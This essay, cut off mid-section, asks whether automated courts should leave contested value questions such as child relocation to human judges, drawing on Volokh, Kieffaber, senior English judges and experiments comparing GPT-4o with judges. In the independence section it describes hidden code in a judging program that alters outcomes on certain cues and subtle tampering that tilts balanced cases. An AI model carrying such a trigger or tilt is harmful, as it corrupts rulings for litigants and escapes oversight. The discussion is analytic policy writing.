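# Reserving contested value decisions for human judges when courts automate

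## What an automated tribunal is and how far courts have gone

An automated tribunal is a court, arbitral body or agency tribunal in which software rather than a person decides who wins. Private companies already run something similar. eBay's platform decides about 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours and reportedly 90% without human intervention, according to *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026), a lecture Sir Geoffrey Vos gave as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. State courts have moved more slowly. Some use software to summarise files or draft rulings, but a judge still signs the result. However, claims are accumulating, software is getting better at law, and several of Britain's most senior judges publicly discussed in 2026 which cases a machine might one day decide alone.

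Some of those cases depend on questions of value that evidence cannot settle. The designers of an automated tribunal have to decide whether to reserve such questions for human judges and, if so, find a way to do it that works across thousands of ordinary cases.

### Machine-made and machine-assisted decisions

In adjudication, a third party settles a dispute with a ruling that binds both sides. The adjudicator works out what happened, identifies the governing law, applies it to the facts, and makes an order. An online tool that suggests a settlement figure does not adjudicate because, like a mediator, it can only propose terms that either side may refuse.

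In an invented small claim, Maya pays a repair shop £300 to mend a laptop. It fails again two weeks later, and she sues to get her money back. The shop answers that the second fault is unrelated to the first. Both sides upload their invoices and messages to the court's website.

In an automated tribunal, software processes the file, concludes that the shop never fixed the original fault, and orders it to repay the £300. The court's system sends the order, and Maya can have it enforced if the shop does not pay. Nobody at the court has opened the file. This is a machine-made decision, meaning a ruling that takes effect without a human having decided the case.

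A judge could use the same software on the same file. It would summarise the messages, find the relevant statute and draft a ruling for £300. She might then read the messages herself, notice that the shop had fixed one of the two faults and warned Maya about the other, and award Maya £120 instead. That would be a machine-assisted decision, a ruling made by a human who used software to research, summarise or draft. *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), a speech by a UK Supreme Court justice, cites a tax judge who stated in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to help produce it.

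If the judge has forty such drafts to clear before lunch, skims Maya's and signs, the ruling carries a human name, but it is doubtful that a human decided anything. Briggs asks whether a litigant in that position is really getting the human judge the public expects. Vos was blunter. If a judge is given 1,000 machine decisions, he said, time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, 2026). Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it properly. To tell which kind of decision a tribunal is producing, a designer therefore has to look at what the judge did with the file, because the signature doesn't show it.

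### Rules, standards and contested values

Four legal ideas matter for everything that follows.

- A rule attaches a fixed result to facts that anyone can check. If a car overstays in a car park, the driver owes a set charge.
- A standard names a quality and leaves the decider to judge whether the facts show it. English consumer law requires Maya's repair shop to work with "reasonable care and skill", and somebody has to say what was reasonable for a nine-year-old laptop.
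- Discretion is the freedom to choose among several outcomes, all of them lawful. An English judge has it when deciding who pays the costs of a lawsuit.
- Precedent is the force that an earlier ruling has over later ones. In England a Supreme Court ruling on a point of law binds every court below, while a county court ruling about Maya's laptop binds only Maya and the shop.

Software complicates the last of these a little. One program may treat ten thousand laptop claims the same way, whether or not its rulings count as precedent, so a single choice about what "reasonable" means can govern a whole class of disputes without any higher court having considered it.

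A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree because they rank values differently, even when they agree on the facts and the legal text. It differs from each of the four, as two cases show.

The first is compensation for a late flight. The European Union's passenger-rights regulation of 2004, in its original text, set fixed sums by distance, from €250 for flights of up to 1,500 kilometres to €600 for the longest. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that passengers who arrive three or more hours late can claim them. Under those terms, a passenger whose 1,200-kilometre flight lands four hours late gets €250. The airline owes nothing if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay, and lawyers have argued at length about whether a strike or a bird in the engine qualifies. Those arguments can be difficult, but they concern what happened and what the phrase covers.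 Once a higher court has ruled on such a question, deciding the next passenger's case is mostly arithmetic.

The second is a separated mother's request to move from England to New Zealand, where she has family and a job, with her seven-year-old son. The father sees the boy every week and would see him perhaps twice a year after the move. English law tells the judge to treat the child's welfare as paramount. Even if both parents accepted every fact in the file, including a psychologist's report that the boy loves them both and would cope either way, two conscientious judges could disagree. One might give more weight to the boy's bond with a father he sees every week, and the other to his growing up with a mother who is settled and supported. Neither another report from the psychologist nor a closer reading of the statute would settle their disagreement.

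The stakes of a case are only a rough guide to whether it requires a contested value judgment. A dispute over a multimillion-euro invoice may require only addition, while an £80 dispute between neighbours can depend on how much noise a family with a disabled child may reasonably make.

### Who decides in Estonia, Frankfurt and Taiwan

Estonia does not have a robot judge, though it is the country people most often name as having one. The story goes back to a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design an AI judge for small claims under €7,000. In a 2022 notice titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, the ministry said there was no such project and no ambition to replace the human judge.

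Estonia does have a fast electronic procedure for payment orders. A creditor files a claim for a fixed sum of money, and the court sends the debtor a demand. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure ends, and the creditor must bring an ordinary case or give up. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an enforceable order. At the time of the ministry's denial, an assistant judge, who is a legally trained court official, issued these orders. Even a fully automated version would never involve deciding between two competing accounts, since any objection takes the case out of the procedure. We would therefore learn something about processing uncontested debts from automating it, but very little about judging.

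The local court in Frankfurt handles thousands of flight claims because Germany's largest airport is in its district. Its tool, Frauke (a German acronym for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator"), extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents. It then offers the judge suitable passages that judges wrote for earlier rulings. The justice ministry of Hesse, the state that developed the tool with IBM, presents Frauke as support and leaves the decision with the judge, even though flight claims are largely arithmetical and the case for automating them is about as strong as it can be.

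In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, announced a more ambitious tool that uses a language model to draft judgments in two common kinds of criminal case: drunk driving, and helping fraudsters by handing over a bank account. Like Hesse, the Judicial Yuan says the draft is for reference and the judge decides. But a Frankfurt judge picks among paragraphs that colleagues have already written and tested, while a judge with a newly generated draft has to check every sentence against the file, in a case that may end in a prison term.

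Official policy in England and Wales draws the same line. HMCTS's *using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) says AI may come to assist with parts of judicial decision-making but rules out replacing judges in "final determinations". The senior judiciary's position statement commits the judiciary to using AI to support judicial decisions, not replace them, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). Arbitration has gone a step further, as the American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes, though a human still reviews the draft award.

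### Claims arrive faster than judges can read them

Every official body wants a human to decide, but in May 2026 Briggs gave the plainest reason to expect that to change. Anyone with reasonable computer skills can now type a rambling account of a grievance into a chatbot and get back a passable statement of claim, for free or for a modest subscription. The chatbot will also advise on whether to sue. Apart from the court's fee, the claimant spends almost nothing. The chatbot advises and drafts in seconds, but court staff and judges need vastly longer just to read the result and respond, before anyone adjudicates. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers.

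Briggs also considers possible solutions and finds most of them unworkable. Ten years ago the civil courts made an annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more judges, but it disappeared during the pandemic and has not returned. Taxpayers are unlikely to fund a big expansion while the criminal courts have a worse backlog. He thinks courts "can't and shouldn't" raise fees to deter claimants, and cites the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in a case that the trade union Unison brought over tribunal fees. Software that summarises documents and checks drafts will help, but he doubts that it can raise productivity nearly enough while humans still do the judging.

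Recent figures suggest that some of this may already be happening. New single claims in UK employment tribunals rose 28% year on year in April to June 2026, and about 70,000 were open at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). But judges in the same report describe the evidence that AI makes claims more complex as anecdotal, and claims can rise for other reasons, such as redundancies or changes in employment law. Some evidence also suggests that AI can reduce reading time. The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told peers that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026).

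Shorter documents may not be enough, though. If claims rise by 28% and the number of judges stays the same, the time per case has to fall by about 22% for the court to keep up (1 − 1/1.28). Suppose a court receives 10,000 claims a year and spends two hours on each, or 20,000 hours in all. If claims rise by 28% and a tool cuts each case to 1 hour 42 minutes, the court needs 21,760 hours, which is 1,760 more than before. If claims double, the time per case must halve, and at some point the easiest time left to cut is the time the judge spends thinking about the case.

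Briggs reports that Brazil's courts have a backlog of around 80 million cases and that judges there issue an average of nine decisions per working day. He is not surprised that AI has caught on in those courts.

### What senior judges would hand over

The judges who have commented disagree on how far automation should go. Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, has warned that AI-made decisions could undermine public trust, and Sir Colin Birss, another senior judge, supports AI assistance as long as it does not replace human reasoning (Legal Cheek, *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice*, 2026). Vos expects machines to take over many routine cases, at first by agreement between the parties, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026) he calls it urgent to work out which judicial decisions "ought never to be taken by AI".

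Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, came nearest to a concrete proposal in a November 2026 conference speech. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he described two ways to introduce AI decision-making. First, the parties to a particular class of dispute might agree to let AI decide their cases. European human rights law already lets people waive parts of their right to a fair trial if they do so voluntarily and with proper information. Second, AI could act as a specialist first-instance decision-maker in areas such as planning, welfare or regulation, with a human court reviewing its rulings. Sales reportedly named low-value civil disputes as another obvious field for experiment and put serious criminal cases in a very different category.

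This was a judge thinking aloud about experiments, and it changes no policy. But the second route differs importantly from Vos's position because it seems to replace the parties' consent with review by a court. That has some appeal, because consent has to come from both sides, and a defendant who owes £300 and benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a ruling within minutes. A scheme that depends on consent might therefore miss many of the small debts that clog the courts. Review needs no one's agreement, but the reviewers must still be able to tell a good judgment from a bad one, and Sales worries in the same speech that judges who let machines do their research and writing will lose that ability.

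A designer can put the human judge at two points in the process, one of which is before the ruling. A reservation is a legal rule that allows only a human to make certain decisions, called reserved decisions. If a reservation covers every request to take a child abroad, for example, the automated tribunal must transfer each such case, or only the reserved question in it, to a human judge before anything takes effect. This transfer is called a referral.

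Humans can also review a ruling after it is made, in several ways. In an appeal as of right, a losing party can demand human review and the reviewer cannot refuse. In discretionary review, the reviewing body chooses which rulings to hear. In an audit, humans examine a sample of rulings that nobody has challenged. For each of these, the law must also set a standard of review, which is how far the reviewer defers to the first ruling. The standard can range from a full rehearing to correcting only plain errors.

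Maya's repair shop shows why a tribunal might want both. No legislature is likely to reserve laptop repairs for human judges, so if the software decides the case wrongly, only review can correct it. But review may come too late in the case of the mother bound for New Zealand. Once she and her son have moved and he has started school there, a successful appeal by the father some months later may not give him back what he lost.

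## Whether contested value questions should stay with humans

Every case reserved for human judges joins the queue that courts hope to shorten through automation, so the parties wait longer than neighbours whose dispute is decided by software. If software could judge the New Zealand case as well as a person, the mother and father might fairly ask what they gain by waiting. Two American lawyers, for different reasons, think the parents would gain very little, and anyone who defends reserving cases for human judges has to answer their arguments.

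### Judging the judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argued that we should assess an AI judge by its rulings and ignore how it produces them. He was writing before chatbots could draft a passable claim, so he treats the technology as a hypothesis. He names his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. It goes roughly like this:

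1. Pick the people the program would replace. A candidate for a supreme court competes with experienced appeal judges, and a candidate for a trial court with ordinary trial judges.
2. Give the program and, say, ten of those judges the same cases, and have each of them write a reasoned opinion in every case.
3. Pass the opinions to a panel of experts, perhaps ten retired judges, without telling them which opinions came from the program.
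4. Ask the experts whether each opinion persuaded them that the result is right. Admiring the craftsmanship is not enough.
5. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average human contestant does, accept it as a judge.

The program only has to match the average because most litigants now get an average judge. Volokh prefers to measure persuasiveness rather than correctness because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and because a side wins an ordinary lawsuit by persuading the judge. He would test fact-finding separately, by having contestants watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know who lied.

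The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one is, and issue the one it rates highest. In Maya's case, it might choose among opinions awarding her £300, £120 and nothing. Volokh compares the final step to a law firm promoting an associate to partner, when the firm stops checking every draft because it has already checked enough of them.

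Volokh gives much the same answer to several objections. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom he quotes, argue that following a rule takes a shared social history and a commitment to the rule, and that a machine has neither. Volokh imagines two programs. Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, while Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If a panel of expert readers finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. Similarly, he argues that a court that wants compassionate rulings can ask the panel which ones are most compassionate, and that it doesn't matter whether the program that wrote them felt anything.

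He thinks the machine has an advantage on prejudice because testers can run the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and make the program forget the first run. Nobody can reliably do that with a human judge. He also points out that public hostility can change. In a 1969 poll, 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation and 62% disapproved, but by 1978, 60% approved and 28% disapproved.

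Volokh concedes that some decisions, such as those on abortion or gun rights, may depend so much on a society's most important values that people will refuse to delegate them. For these he would allow an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council", whose members might be chosen more for wisdom or moral character than for legal skill. The council could choose which of the AI's rulings to review, or Congress could reserve whole subjects by a general rule. He guesses, half in jest, that this would leave the AI chief justice with 90% of the job.

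He also notes that about half of the US Supreme Court's opinions from the 2010 to 2017 terms were unanimous, and that more than two-thirds had at most two dissents. These are some of the hardest cases in the country, so cases that raise contested value questions may well be a minority even there. But judges can also reach unanimity by deciding a case on a narrow ground and leaving the value question unresolved.

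### When the evaluators disagree

The exception deserves more weight than Volokh gives it, because his test starts to measure something else once the evaluators rank values differently.

Suppose ten retired family judges are evaluating rulings on requests to move abroad with a child. Six give more weight to the child's bond with the parent who stays behind, and four to the home the other parent can offer abroad. The cases are finely balanced, and no opinion, however well written, changes anyone's mind. The human contestants refuse half of the requests and allow the other half. A refusal persuades six evaluators and a permission persuades four, so the average human opinion persuades five. A program that refuses every request persuades six and passes the test. If the panel had split the other way, a program that allowed every request would have passed instead.

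In reality a good opinion would change some minds. But Volokh accepts that evaluators' moral views will affect what persuades them, that different AI judges may win before different panels, and that choosing between them may remain a political process. The panel is checking the program's competence when it evaluates flight claims, but in relocation cases its majority's choice of software in effect makes law for every separated family in the country.

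The program would still have the advantage of treating all the parents in the example alike. With human judges, half of them lose because of which judge they happened to get, and Volokh counts that kind of luck as a form of inequality. Whether the program is an improvement depends on who chose the ranking of values it applies and what gave them the right to choose it.

### A machine that could flip a coin

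Kieffaber's 2025 article *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* makes no exception for contested values. It addresses textualists, who hold that a judge should apply the ordinary meaning of the words the legislature enacted, whatever the judge thinks of the results. Kieffaber imagines a new democratic republic in 2030 where human legislators write the statutes and a state-run language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. A citizen can describe something she plans to do and ask whether it is legal, and the answer binds Judge.AI if she goes ahead and someone takes her to court. Kieffaber stipulates that the machine is neutral and works perfectly.

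Kieffaber's argument has two premises. The first is that textualism's only ultimate purpose is predictability. Textualists also appeal to democracy, but Kieffaber replies that a large enough majority can vote away any freedom, so democracy can't guarantee good laws. He thinks it can only offer rules that people know in advance. The second premise is that human judges make law less predictable because they are biased, make mistakes, and read vague words differently, whereas a single machine would decide every case the same way. He concludes that a textualist should welcome Judge.AI, and that anyone who recoils from it is only a "textualist until", someone who follows the text until mercy, precedent or justice seems more important.

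Some legal words, like "reasonable" and "cruel", have no settled meaning. Kieffaber says Judge.AI could flip a coin in those cases, as long as it announces the result before anyone acts and then sticks to it. Human reviewers would correct only glitches and obvious drafting errors. People who disliked a result could ask the legislature to amend the statute.

A coin toss could settle some questions tolerably well. If it had settled whether a bird in the engine counts as an "extraordinary circumstance", airlines could have adjusted their fares and passengers could have bought insurance. The mother who wants to move to New Zealand would gain much less. Learning early that she would lose would save her some legal fees, but where her son grows up would still depend on a coin toss.

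Flipping a coin also doesn't settle which cases are alike. If it comes up "refuse" for a seven-year-old who sees his father every week, someone still has to decide whether the same answer covers a fourteen-year-old who wants to go. That requires deciding which differences matter, which brings back the value question the coin was supposed to avoid.

The first premise is also doubtful. Kieffaber acknowledges that most of the textualists he cites treat democracy as equal in importance to predictability. A judge who defers to a statute because elected people wrote it has no similar reason to defer to a coin. He ends by telling readers to either give a complete account of objective good or accept the machine. But a legislature doesn't need to know which parent is right to see that informed people disagree and to want a person to decide. Still, his demand that critics say exactly where their "until"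 begins is fair, and anyone drafting a reservation will have to meet it.

### Who gets to choose

The arguments for reserving decisions for human judges start from different premises, and they do not all justify reserving the same decisions. Some, if sound, would justify having a human judge decide every case. Others would justify reserving only contested value questions, or only the final say.

Briggs calls the replacement of judges by AI a "democratic question". The public lives with the rulings and pays for the courts, so he thinks the public should decide, with judges contributing to the debate but not settling it. He guesses that people would accept a robot's decision about a second-hand kettle bought on eBay but would want a human when much more is at stake, and that the boundary between the two is hard to define and may move. He bases this on discussions during his review of the civil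 courts ten years ago and cites no survey.

The argument that the public should choose which decisions to give to software does not by itself favour human judges, who in England are also unelected. If Parliament debated the matter and voted to let software decide relocation cases, the public would have had its choice. Some other argument is needed to settle which decisions should stay with humans.

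The argument for leaving these decisions to human judges is stronger where a statute leaves the ranking of values open, as the welfare rule does in the New Zealand case. If software decides every such case, whoever built or selected it has chosen one weighting of those values for the whole country without a vote.

A legislature could fix this by choosing the weights itself. For instance, it could require courts to refuse a parent's request to move a child abroad if the child sees the other parent every week, unless staying would endanger the child. The rule would be harsh, but a machine could apply most of it, and voters would know whom to blame. Until a legislature does something like this, democratic authority is a reason to reserve contested value questions in particular for human judges.

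The bigger practical danger is that nobody makes the choice. Briggs describes how the English civil courts went digital. In 2016 he recommended a committee to think through the rules for online courts in advance. Parliament did not legislate for one until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any final rules. Meanwhile, the courts used temporary "pilot" directions. One of these, written in a hurry, stayed in force for almost ten years. Officials and judges did discuss the underlying objectives, but in private.

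If AI enters the courts in the same way, software could be deciding value questions for years before the public hears about it. A statute that reserves these questions for human judges keeps software from deciding them until the legislature allows it.

### The last resort and the wait to reach it

In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) gave three reasons to hesitate before letting machines judge. The first is that courts are everyone's last resort. Once appeals are over, almost nothing can correct a wrong decision, because Parliament is unlikely to change the law to reverse one routine award of damages.

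That is true of human mistakes as well, so the argument needs another premise. It could be that human judges catch errors that machines miss, but this is an empirical claim and may well be false for something like flight compensation. Another possible premise is that the state owes a human hearing to a person who has nowhere else to turn. A human appeal would satisfy that duty even if a machine had made the first decision, so this premise supports reserving only the final decision for humans.

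However, the machine's ruling is final in practice when people have a right of appeal but cannot afford to use it. If an appeal cost Maya's repair shop £1,000, to take an invented figure, the owner would be unlikely to bring one over £300.

Vos's second reason is that machines may never fully imitate human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight. Volokh's answer about compassionate rulings partly addresses this, provided the evaluators agree on what compassion requires. Kieffaber is less sympathetic to this idea. He thinks that Jean Valjean, the bread thief of *Les Misérables*, stole partly because he hoped for a lenient judge, and that a machine known to show no mercy would have deterred him. That reasoning may apply to people who weigh the risks before they act, but it has little relevance to cases about an illness, a separation or a bereavement that nobody chose.

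The best argument against reserving these decisions for human judges is delay, which Vos himself raises. He says an AI could assess personal injury damages from the published authorities in a couple of minutes, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. If the claimant can't work, two years without the money is a serious injustice in itself.

But delay is a much stronger objection to a broad reservation than to a narrow one. The illustrative court from before has 20,000 hours of judges' time a year. If claims double to 20,000 and the law reserves all of them for judges, each gets an hour. If it reserves one in ten, each of those 2,000 claims gets ten hours, minus whatever time judges spend on appeals and audits. Automating routine cases could therefore give judges time to decide the rest carefully, but only if the government keeps paying for the same number of judges. A treasury that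 has just bought an automated tribunal may want to pay for fewer.

### A judge who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a liberal democracy, those who judge others should themselves be vulnerable to the same processes and effects. A program that rules on evictions does not meet this requirement because, unlike a human judge, it could never face eviction itself.

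Volokh comes close to the role-reversal argument when he discusses a 1968 Russian song about lawyers who defended Soviet dissidents. In it, a lawyer looks at the judges, sees "the same kind of people as me", and says they should be ashamed not to understand other people. Volokh responds that we want wise and compassionate judgments and can do without wise and compassionate judges. But this rejects the argument's premise without refuting it. The argument concerns the standing of the person who decides, so even a flawless opinion from a machine would not answer it.

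A better reply is that real judges could rarely change places with the people before them. A well-paid judge is unlikely to fall behind on rent, and a judge who is a citizen won't face deportation. Jurors are more likely to share the circumstances of the people they judge. Defenders of the argument can say that being subject to the same law is a matter of equal status, which has value even when the judge is unlikely ever to be in the other person's position. That seems right to a point, but it makes the benefit to a tenant rather abstract, and she may prefer a faster or more accurate ruling.

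If the argument succeeds, it covers all judging, even parking charges, because they are an exercise of power too. But few people would insist on a human judge for a parking charge, and there is a principled reason not to. When a rule leaves the decider no real choice, the legislators have already made the judgment, and they have to pay parking charges like everyone else. On this narrower reading, reversibility matters most when the decider has to choose between values or has discretion over a punishment.

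### Reasons that someone can answer for

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas argues that debates about AI judges focus too much on outputs, such as whether the rulings conform to the law. He thinks they neglect the process, including whether the decider can explain the decision and answer for it. He doesn't conclude that machines should never replace judges.

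Volokh openly asks only for a persuasive explanation from his AI judge, "not … a true account of why the result was reached". He quotes a draft of *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), in which Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn that nothing guarantees that a machine's stated reasons match what the algorithm actually did.

He replies that human judges are no better. They often can't say why they believed one witness over another, and he cites research which found that judges' feelings about litigants influence their decisions in ways the law doesn't allow. Some judges favour lawyers who are friends or who contributed to their election campaigns, and some are hoping for promotion. A busy judge may decide a motion in one line, whereas the program could write full reasons every time.

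This is a good reply in most cases. A passenger who receives €250 can check the reasons against the regulation, and it makes no difference to her whether those reasons caused the ruling. The relocation case is different because two opposite opinions could both pass the check, and Volokh's program has written both. If the father asks why it issued the one that sends his son to New Zealand, the only further answer is that that opinion scored higher for persuasiveness.

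A human judge takes a position on how to weigh the boy's interests, and other people can hold her to it, even though she too could have written either opinion and may be wrong about her own motives. The father's lawyer can ask why she weighed things differently last month, and an appeal court can criticise her by name. A judge who merely signs a machine's draft can't answer for the decision in this way, and neither can the machine. Of all the arguments for a reservation, this one about accountability fits contested value questions most closely.

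### Who controls the model

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), Christoph Winter is fairly optimistic that better systems can reduce discrimination and opacity. He is less optimistic about judicial independence. He argues that as power shifts from human judges to advanced AI, it remains unclear how to protect that independence and, with it, the separation of powers.

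Briggs similarly worries that, while judges take an oath and answer to professional standards, the AI platforms belong to a very small number of mainly American corporations that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. He suspects that court procedure rules will not be enough to control them and that some new kind of regulation may have to be created from scratch.

Even Volokh calls security a major concern. One program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so someone who corrupted it would gain far more than by bribing a single judge. He imagines hidden code that changes the outcome only when certain cues appear in a case. Software that no one had tampered with would have weaknesses too, and a rich litigant with access to a copy could test thousands of versions of a claim to find the wording that wins.

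Human courts have also been corrupt. Volokh cites an account of Chicago in the 1970s and 1980s according to which half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system "could be bought or made to comply". For automated courts, he suggests inspecting the code and having several programs from competing suppliers vote on each case, although he admits that people may be unable to read the decision structures that machine learning produces. Kieffaber proposes checks and balances against "ambitious IT departments" but doesn't say what they would be.

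Contested value questions make tampering especially hard to detect. If someone altered a flight-claims program to pay €200 where the regulation requires €250, any passenger who read the regulation could prove it. But suppose someone slightly altered a program that decides whether landlords have acted reasonably, so that landlords won 55% of the evenly balanced disputes instead of 50%. Over 10,000 such disputes, that would change 500 results, and no single ruling would look indefensible.

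The independence argument applies beyond value questions, since a government that secretly controlled the model could also falsify arithmetic if nobody checked. It supports giving humans the power to inspect, overrule and replace the model in every kind of case. The case for also reserving the first decision for humans is strongest on contested value questions, where inspection works worst, and where the state or the software's owner is a party. Even then, a judge who relies on the same compromised model for research and drafting could pass on its bias. Volokh says of AI law clerks that a human supervisor may catch some of the problems but not all.

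### Law that stops changing

Vos's third reason is that a machine's decision reflects the state of knowledge at one point in time, without the continuing development of human thought. He accepts that this may be fine for a while, but he worries about a later generation that can no longer check the machine's decisions and so has little influence on the law. Re and Solow-Niederman likewise fear AI adjudicators that stay "fundamentally unchanging" through events that human judges would react to. Rebecca Crootof adds, in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), that turning legal rules into code gives them a new kind of permanence. She thinks this could slow the law's development even in courts where humans and machines work together.

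Volokh answers that we could replace the AI judges every three years and rerun the test each time. If that made the law too volatile, the evaluators could serve staggered eighteen-year terms. He also points out that influential human judges tend to preserve the values they grew up with, so a regularly updated machine might reflect public attitudes more closely.

Kieffaber would leave all legal change to the legislature. He predicts that citizens' queries would expose countless flaws in the statutes, and that a "culture of amendment" would develop to fix them. Yet he agrees that common law, which judges build up case by case, tends to be better and more cohesive than statute law. He also concedes that if America switched to his system tomorrow, Congress would be "woefully ill-equipped" for it.

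Replacing the software would update its values, but it would not replace the way courts learn from disagreement. One judge finds that a familiar standard gives a bad result in an unusual case, another judge disagrees, and a higher court compares the two. A tribunal that treats every family identically never produces that disagreement, so the higher court may not notice that anything is wrong. The evaluators would also need a source of expertise. Volokh accepts that there might one day be no retired human judges left to sit on the panel, and expects that scholars or activists who know the legal system could do the job. But they would be assessing judicial work that neither they nor anyone around them had done.

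This argument requires human judges to hear only enough contested cases, including small ones, to notice when the law needs to change and to stay good at the work. A court might manage that by sending one noise dispute in twenty to a human judge and leaving the rest to the machine. The neighbours in the other nineteen disputes would benefit only from better law, eventually. If they are also entitled to a human judge, it must be for one of the other reasons.

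## How AI judges decide when values pull against rules

Volokh would assess an AI judge by how well its opinions persuade experts. Other researchers have given the same case to language models and human judges, changed a legally irrelevant detail, and checked whether the ruling changed. Their results show fairly clearly how the tested models ruled when sympathy conflicted with the rule, but it is much harder to say whether the models or the human judges ruled better.

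### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, designed the experiment for human judges. They adapted a real appeal from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, making the defendant either easy or hard to sympathise with for reasons that had no bearing on the legal question. They also varied whether an earlier ruling, which they describe as a weak precedent, supported his position or went against it. Each of the 31 US federal judges who took part saw only one of the four resulting versions.

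The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The sample was small, with about eight judges seeing each version, so a gap of that size amounts to roughly seven people voting differently.

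Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The precedent strongly affected its rulings and the defendant's character did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) had earlier reported that 91 students from elite American law schools, given the same test, also followed the law and ignored the defendant's character.

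Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

The summary, which the chatbot Claude drafted and the two authors lightly edited, attributes this behaviour to the model's architecture. But the experiment can't show that, because it varied only the instructions, not the model. Posner suggested a more plausible cause in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models learn from the "official story" of law in published opinions, without access to the motives behind them. The human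 half of the experiment fits this explanation. If judges respond to a defendant's character but write only about precedent and policy, a model trained on their writing will learn to disregard character.

### When following the rule is a fault

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and earlier rulings to the facts without asking whether the result is fair. Legal realists, by contrast, think that fairness, sympathy and likely consequences also shape what judges decide, whether or not judges admit it.

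In many cases formalism is what the parties should get. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz describes an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) in which judges had to decide whether an immigrant who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Half the judges read that a client had hired him to find someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. The others read that he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The story influenced their answers, although the passport was the same. His reasons for coming might properly reduce his sentence, but they have no bearing on whether he forged the document.

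Katz found something similar in two studies, with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. In one of his four cases, participants decided whether people who leave out dispensers of drinking water are littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Sympathy affected the laypeople's judgments in all four cases and the practitioners' in two. It had less effect when Katz told participants to follow the plain meaning of the words rather than the legislature's intention or good policy. If reading the words literally makes people less partial, a machine that does so by default could help a court decide more impartially.

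Formalism is a fault when a judge is supposed to temper a rule or has no rule to apply. For example, if a mother wants to move to New Zealand with her son, her claim falls under a welfare standard, and a judge can't determine how much the boy's weekly visits are worth from a precedent about another family. A formalist judge might still find the nearest earlier case and follow it.

Posner and Saran argue that the human judges' apparent weakness in the war-crimes appeal is really a strength. They say human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. They also argue that since GPT performed almost exactly like the students, we must conclude that it is worse than professional judges, unless we think students make better judges. Norton and Rapoport quote this passage in *Cyber-U*, a 2025 column in a bankruptcy journal.

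This doesn't quite follow, because professional judges may be better overall and still be too easily swayed by an appealing defendant. The experimenters chose characteristics with no legal relevance, so we can't tell from the judges' votes whether they reflect wisdom or prejudice. A judge who gives little weight to a weak precedent may also be using the skill that students lack, which would be a better argument for the judges than their sympathy is.

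Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she might rule aloud instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may get a ruling they will regret, and suggests they settle. An upheld-or-reversed score would miss these actions. The loser gets the same order as from a formalist machine, but the higher court learns that the rule is causing trouble.

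### A car accident with a right answer

The war-crimes result did not recur when judges decided a more ordinary case. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a realistic case file and 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident claim. Some American states use a fixed rule for this, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened, while others use a standard, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. The experiment varied the correct legal answer, whether a rule or a standard governed, and which party was more sympathetic.

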